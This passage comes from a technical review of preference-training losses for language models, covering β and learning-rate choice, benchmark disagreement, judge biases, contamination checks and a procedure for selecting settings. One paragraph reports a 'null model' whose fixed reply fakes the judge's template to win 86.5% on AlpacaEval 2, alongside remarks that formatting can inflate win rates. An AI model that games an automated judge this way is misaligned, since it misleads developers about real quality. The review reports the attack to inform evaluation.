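| Li, 1.5B, GSM8K | 1 | 1 | DPO ahead by 11.5 points |
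| Li, 7B, GSM8K | 1 | 1 | SimPO ahead by 2.0 points |

The loss given the larger search doesn't reliably win. Leaving aside Li's untuned runs, SimPO tends to lead on chat benchmarks and DPO leads on maths. The choice of setting can matter more than any of these differences. Mahadik and colleagues found a gap of about 295 Elo points between the best and worst DPO settings for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the best would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. The worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. Each setting had only one training run, so luck probably widened the gap somewhat.

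### How the choice of benchmark changes the lead

Meng and colleagues score the same models on several measures, so their results also show how much SimPO's lead over DPO depends on the measure used. The figures are in percentage points.

| Setup | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +6.4 | +8.3 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +5.3 | +9.9 | +4.7 |
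| Llama-3-Base | +3.8 | +4.8 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | +4.4 | +2.6 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | +5.5 | 0.0 | +1.3 |

In the last row, SimPO and DPO have the same raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, and its whole lead comes from the length correction. On Mistral-Base, its answers were 26% longer than DPO's, and the correction reduced its lead. Raw win rates alone would show a large advantage for SimPO on Mistral-Base and none on Llama 3 with the better labels.

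Chat benchmarks tend to rank settings similarly. Mahadik and colleagues ranked DPO settings by four chat benchmarks and by seven fixed tests of abilities such as maths, science and common sense. For each model size, they averaged the rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks within each group. The averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks and from −0.10 to 0.27 for the fixed tests. Some disagreement among the fixed tests is natural, because they measure different abilities. The chat benchmarks could agree because they measure real quality or because their model judges share preferences.

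### What a model judge can reward

The best-known weakness of model judges is a bias toward longer answers. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. Longer answers may also contain more useful detail, so the correlation doesn't prove that the judge was wrong.

AlpacaEval's length control corrects only for length, not for headings, lists, a confident tone or factual errors that the judge misses. In one example from Meng and colleagues, the DPO and SimPO models list similar signs that someone is interested in a conversation, and the researchers prefer SimPO's answer because it groups the signs under headings. The headings may well make the answer easier to read, but a loss that mostly trains a model to add them could raise its win rate without improving its content.

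In an extreme case, an answer can win without responding to the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that gives the same fixed reply to every prompt. The reply included a fake copy of the template that the judge reads, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Length control doesn't prevent this, because such a reply can be any length. Ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce this trick, but the result shows that a high win rate doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

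Scoring the same answers with a second judge helps detect preferences peculiar to one judge model. Mahadik and colleagues used a Qwen and a Gemma judge. For models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, the two judges' rankings of DPO settings correlated at 0.90 or higher. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, since both judges could favor the same style.

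Human votes are a more independent check. Meng and colleagues developed their SimPO-trained Gemma 2 model using only automated scores, then submitted it to Chatbot Arena, where it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. This suggests that the gains weren't only an artefact of the automated judge. But they didn't submit a DPO version, so the votes don't show which loss people prefer.

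### The cost in mathematics

A loss can also score best on chat benchmarks while making a model worse at something else. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, for models from the SimPO paper. It includes KTO, a loss that uses answers labelled individually as good or bad.

| Setup | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
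| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 |

On Mistral-Base, SimPO had the best length-controlled win rate, 21.5% against KTO's 13.1%, but KTO was 16 points ahead in maths. With 1,319 test problems, each Mistral-Base maths score has a standard error of a little over 1 point, so DPO and SimPO are level and both have clearly declined. KTO lowered maths accuracy in the other three setups, so it doesn't reliably prevent this decline.

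Averaging across tests can hide such a decline. On six standard tests including GSM8K, the Mistral-Base average rose from 57.3% to 59.2% with DPO and 59.3% with SimPO. Large gains on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, outweighed the losses in maths.

The training data probably matters more here than the loss. UltraFeedback consists largely of general chat prompts. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths preferences instead, DPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 66.8% to 83.0%. Meng and colleagues also suggest that a mismatch in the tests' prompt format may explain part of the decline, in which case the models' ability fell less than their scores did.

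Changing the loss can recover some of the accuracy, but it can also lower the win rate. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct with the better labels, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. Whether to keep the term therefore depends on which benchmark is used to choose.

The learning rate involves a similar trade-off, but its direction varies. On Llama 3, SimPO's higher learning rates helped chat scores and hurt maths. Mahadik and colleagues found the reverse for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DPO. The best setting for chat used a learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$, while the best for the fixed tests used one five times higher. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not reliably protect other abilities, and developers have to measure the trade-off on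 the model they are training.

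## How laboratories choose settings and check them

Developers who publish their preference-training recipes mostly tune the learning rate and the amount of data. They tend to reuse β from an earlier recipe without tuning it. In the best-documented recipes, developers also evaluate each run on a broad set of tests, because a setting that scores best on chat benchmarks can reduce accuracy on other tasks.

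### Published settings

Zephyr-7B, which helped make DPO popular in autumn 2023, used β = 0.1, according to *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3.1's developers later added a supervised term to the DPO loss. In late 2024, the Allen Institute for AI published its own recipe for training Llama 3.1 base models, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which uses length-normalised DPO. The institute kept this loss for *Olmo 3* a year later.

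Every model in the table used β = 5, with no target margin and no supervised term.

| Model | Learning rate | What the developers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | loss, β, learning rate and number of epochs |
| Tülu 3 70B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | learning rate, on two data mixes |
| Tülu 3 405B | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | very little, because of the cost |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | learning rate, amount of data, length filter |
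| Olmo 3 Think 7B | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | learning rate, amount of data |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | $7 \times 10^{-8}$ | learning rate, amount of data |

The shared β of 5 gives each nat of log-probability less weight in longer responses. On a 500-token answer, the weight is 0.01, about the same as in plain DPO at β = 0.01. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and on a 10,000-token response the weight drops to 0.0005.

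The learning rates don't follow a simple rule either. Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO rate was 80 times lower than its SFT rate, while the 7B Think model's was 625 times lower. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) gives a preference-training rate about ten times lower than the SFT rate, for example $10^{-6}$, for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. SmolLM3 used a different loss, APO-zero, and gained 15 to 20 points on tests such as IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows precise instructions.

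In the lecture, Lambert also lists two other recent models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with a second loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used length-normalised DPO, but gives no constants for either. Lambert suggests that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance than DPO, so we may learn little about the strongest models from the table.

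Lambert and Morrison's team complained in 2024 that most successful models came with limited information about their data, code or recipes. Outsiders can't recover an unreported β from the finished model, because a different combination of β and learning rate could have moved the model just as far from its starting point.

### Where β = 5 came from

The value goes back at least to a small search by Lambert and colleagues on UltraFeedback, starting from an early Tülu 3 SFT model. The table shows the average score across their tests for each length-normalised DPO run.

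| β | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | 55.7 |
| 2 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 53.4 |
| 10 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.2 |
| 15 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 56.1 |
| 5 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 57.3 |

In the three-epoch runs, the score rose with β up to 15, the largest value tried. The best run used β = 5 and only one epoch, but the search included no one-epoch runs at 10 or 15, so a larger β might have done better. Compared with the three-epoch run at β = 5, the team gained 3.9 points by training for less time, 2.7 by lowering the learning rate and 2.3 by raising β to 15. All three changes should limit how far training moves the model, which is consistent with the overoptimisation results.

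The search is weaker evidence about which loss is best, because it included only one run of plain DPO (55.2) and two of SimPO (51.8 and 52.9), compared with six of the length-normalised loss.

*GroupDPO* (2026) reports a later test on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct SFT model, using a version of DPO that trains on groups of eight responses. This loss appears to be length-normalised too, judging by the β values. The table gives the average score across six maths benchmarks at two points in training, apparently numbered by step.

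| β | Weight of supervised term | Earlier checkpoint | Step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 38.2 (step 200) | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 50.6 (step 500) | 46.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 50.7 (step 600) | 47.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 51.2 (step 600) | 50.4 |
| 15 | 1 | 51.1 (step 1,100) | 49.6 |

At β = 2 without a supervised term, the final model scored zero on all six benchmarks. With that term, β made almost no difference at the earlier checkpoints, but by the end, models with a larger β had lost less. The two checkpoints at β = 15 are only 39 steps apart and differ by 1.5 points, so gaps of that size are probably noise.

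This makes the length of training as important a setting as β. Olmo 3's developers varied the amount of preference data for this reason. In their tests, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition maths were still rising. The best stopping point therefore depends on which tasks the developer cares about. (The final Instruct model trained on 260,000 pairs, but from a different mixture.)

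### Development and unseen tests

A developer who tries many settings will partly fit them to the tests used to choose them. Lambert and colleagues measured this by splitting their tests into a development suite and an unseen suite that covered most of the same skills. They did not look at unseen scores while developing the models, but they read exploratory models' answers to one unseen maths test to refine its prompt and answer checker, so the separation wasn't total. The unseen suite also had no safety test.

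The table shows how much the DPO stage changed scores on one development test and one unseen test for each skill, in percentage points.

| Skill (development / unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU / GPQA) | +2.8 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard / AGIEval) | −2.1 | +5.6 | −0.9 | +1.8 |
| Maths (MATH / DeepMind Mathematics) | +10.5 | +0.7 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
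| Coding (HumanEval / BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +10.8 |
| Instructions (IFEval / IFEval-OOD) | +8.3 | +6.3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average | +3.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +3.3 |

On average, the gains carried over to the unseen tests, but the 70B result depends heavily on BigCodeBench, where the team used only 148 problems. Excluding coding tests, the 70B model gained 3.2 points on the development tests and 1.5 on the unseen ones.

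The clearest failure to generalise was in maths, where both models gained at least 8 points on MATH but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. The developers attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that extracted their answers. The gains come from the whole DPO stage, including the choice of data, so we can't tell from them how much of the overfitting came from β or the learning rate.

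The final 8B model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, which has the same structure but different instructions. The team concludes that models generally overfit to IFEval, but the new instructions may simply be harder. Comparing gains is therefore more informative than comparing scores, and during DPO the 8B model improved almost as much on IFEval-OOD as on IFEval.

*Olmo 3* has a similar pair of tests, with IFEval for development and IFBench as the unseen test.

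| Change during DPO | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Think 32B | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Instruct 7B | +0.3 | +1.9 |
| Instruct 32B | −0.4 | +6.6 |

None of the four models improved more on IFEval, the development test, than on IFBench, the unseen test, so there is no sign that the DPO stage overfitted to IFEval. IFBench is a less independent test of the reinforcement learning that followed, because the prompts used in that stage included instructions from IFBench's training set.

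### Contamination and repeated runs

Test questions can also end up in the preference data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), on the earlier Tülu 2 models, reports that UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA. A model trained on a copy that still contains them may therefore score higher on TruthfulQA because it has already seen the questions.

Olmo 3's developers search for such overlaps by comparing runs of eight consecutive tokens. They remove a training example if it contains at least half of a test item's runs, ignoring common phrases and strings of maths symbols. *SmolTulu* (2024) describes an outside check of the Tülu 3 preference data. The highest contamination rate was 2.72%, for the factual test PopQA, and there were no matches for GSM8K or IFEval.

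Preference data can be related to IFEval even when text matching finds zero overlap. Lambert and colleagues wrote some of their preference prompts by adding instructions of the types that IFEval uses. Text matching can't detect this kind of targeting, and it can also miss reworded questions. An unseen test suite is a better check for both problems.

Repeating runs helps to distinguish a good setting from one that scored well by chance, but how much it helps depends on which step the developers repeat. The scores for the smaller Olmo 3 models are averages over three runs, which the developers say reduces variation from the model's own randomness. They appear to have generated the answers three times from one trained model, so the averages would not account for variation between training runs.

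Khorasani and colleagues tested their method, which uses margins from annotators, with all twelve combinations of two versions of the loss, three learning rates and two training lengths, and they report every result. They trained some of the combinations with a second seed and got similar win rates. They present the comparison as a check on sensitivity and did not use it to choose the best combination.

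### Human checks and untargeted abilities

Olmo 3's developers also read the models' answers to a set of questions, which they call "vibe tests". For the Instruct model, they filtered the preference data so that preferred answers weren't much longer than rejected ones. This lowered scores on maths tests that reward long reasoning, but the readers almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the team chose the model that gave them. At 7 billion parameters, this model was also stronger after reinforcement learning.

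Reading a model's answers can catch faults that benchmarks miss. During SmolLM3's development, it exposed a bug that removed custom system prompts from the training samples, according to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note*. But it is a poor way to judge small differences between models, especially if the readers know which model wrote each answer.

Laboratories can instead use human judgements to select the automated judge. For one unseen test, Lambert and colleagues collected four human judgements on each pair of answers from 16 models, then compared several judge models and scoring methods with the majority view. Their final method agreed with people 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (67%).

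Developers also need to test abilities that the preference data don't cover. Olmo 3's Instruct data, for example, included about 228,000 tool-use examples in the SFT stage and none in the DPO stage. At the learning rate and β used, the 7B model's tool-use scores still rose after DPO, from 48.9% to 49.6% on a function-calling test and from 74.2% to 79.8% on questions that required web search.

Training after DPO can change a model's scores. The 32B Instruct model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 42.2% to 69.7% during DPO, then fell to 59.8% after reinforcement learning, so a few points gained on that benchmark by tuning β could easily disappear. Olmo 3's developers allowed for this by running reinforcement learning on two DPO models, one with the best average score and one with better answers in the vibe tests, and choosing between them afterwards.

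### Searching on smaller models

Cost is the main reason to search on a small model first. Tülu 3's DPO stage took 10 hours on 8 GPUs for the 8B model and 19 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70B model. A grid of 12 runs would use 960 GPU-hours at 8B and about 14,600 at 70B. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Olmo 3's developers assume, the grid would cost about $1,900 at 8B and $29,000 at 70B.

β = 5 carried over from the early search to a model with 405 billion parameters, where DPO raised the average score from 77.5 to 79.6. The MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9, however, and the team had no budget to try other values. The result shows that β = 5 is workable at that size, but not that it is best.

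Learning rates transfer less reliably. For the 70B model, Lambert and colleagues tried four rates on one data mix and two of those rates on the final mix.

| Learning rate | First data mix | Final data mix |
|---|---|---|
| $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.1 | not tried |
| $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.1 | not tried |
| $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 72.7 | 71.1 |

The highest rate was the best on the first data mix but the worse of the two tried on the final mix, even though the model size was the same. A search on a small model therefore needs to use the final data.

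The best learning rate also varies between models of similar size and between losses. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate chosen for DPO was $10^{-7}$ on Mistral-7B-Instruct and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The paper's own variant of DPO used about three times DPO's rate on all three models tested.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies whether a learning rate carries over between models with different numbers of layers. Its DPO runs track the loss on held-out pairs. With β fixed, these losses are comparable, but in the Qwen3 experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the setting with the lowest held-out loss was often poor for chat. A learning rate that transfers by this measure may therefore still need adjusting.

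Very small models also tend to overoptimise sooner, so a search at that size may favour settings that are too cautious for larger models. Small models are most useful for ruling out settings that fail badly. Laboratories should retune at least the learning rate on the full-size model.

### Imitating other values of β at generation time

A developer can also explore other values of β without training again. *Decoding-time realignment*, the method that Liu and colleagues introduced, mixes the outputs of the reference model and one trained model. It follows from the optimal policy, $\pi^*_\beta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing β by a number λ raises the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power λ. That factor is proportional to $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so

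$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^\lambda$$

As with DPO's $Z(x)$, nobody can compute the normalising constant for whole responses. Liu and colleagues therefore work one token at a time and combine the two models' next-token scores, as ε-DPO does:

$$\lambda f_\theta + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{ref}}$$

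The mixture equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. At λ = 2, it approximates a model trained with half the β. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the reference model gives the second a probability of 40% while the trained model gives it 70%. The mixture gives it 56% at λ = 0.5 and 89% at λ = 2.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a summarisation model that they had trained with reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. They used the method to imitate training at values of β from 0.01 to 0.2, and also retrained the model at those values. A judge model compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, and in both cases a β below 0.1 worked better. With the released Zephyr models, however, the text started to lose coherence at λ = 10.

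There is less reason to trust the method for DPO. It assumes that a retrained model would reach the optimum for its β, in which case halving β would double every log-ratio gap. In Kruzhilov's DPO runs, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 raised the mean gap from 45 to only 75, rather than 90. Those runs used plain SGD, so the mismatch may be smaller with AdamW. For DPO runs of limited length, mixing probably exaggerates the effect of a smaller β, but it can still help in choosing which direction to search.

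Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. This is acceptable for a few hundred test prompts, and the developer can then retrain at the most promising values. Averaging the two models' weights avoids this but gives worse results. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes training a single model to match the mixture, so that it runs at normal speed.

### Which training signals help

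KL divergence on the model's own answers is the most useful signal, because it puts runs with different β, learning rates and lengths on one scale. No single KL value is best for every model. If the runs with the highest KL score worst on the development tests, the search has probably gone past the best settings. If they score best, the search should extend towards a smaller β or a higher learning rate. The log-ratio gap without β takes less compute and also shows how far the model has moved, but only on the pairs in the dataset.

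The probability of preferred responses can fall harmlessly during training, so it is more useful as a warning sign than as a target. A large fall is still a reason to inspect the answers, particularly in maths or safety training.

Held-out ranking accuracy is a poor basis for choosing settings, because it can keep rising after the win rate has started to fall. Accuracy near 50% does show that a model has learned almost nothing from the preference pairs. The loss and the reward gap are even worse for comparing values of β, because both are calculated using β.

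### A selection procedure

The procedure below combines these findings. Each step has some support, but the evidence doesn't include a test of the whole procedure against a simpler search.

1. **Vary β and the learning rate together, in steps of about three.** For plain DPO, a reasonable grid has β at 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the learning rate at $10^{-7}$, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, which makes 12 runs. For length-normalised DPO, multiply β by the typical response length. At 400 tokens, the same range runs from 1.2 to 40. Save several checkpoints from each run, since the best one may come early.

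2. **Screen the runs before the expensive tests.** Measure KL on the model's own answers and the change in probability of preferred responses, and read some of the answers. Drop runs that produce repetitive or incoherent text. Don't drop a run only because its preferred responses became less probable.

3. **Choose on a development set.** It should include tasks that the preference data don't target as well as the ones they do. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.

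4. **Retrain the best two or three settings with new seeds.** If their scores are too close to separate, the one with the lower KL is the safer choice, because it has moved less from a model whose abilities are already known.

5. **Test the chosen model once on unseen tasks.** Compare its gain over the SFT model with the gain on the development set. Anyone who goes back and changes a setting after seeing these scores needs a new unseen set.

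6. **Report the number of runs for every method, including the baselines.** As Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) puts it, published reports "only show what worked". Readers need the number of failed and discarded runs to judge how much of a small lead could come from luck, and a table of all the scores would also show them how sensitive the method is to its settings.
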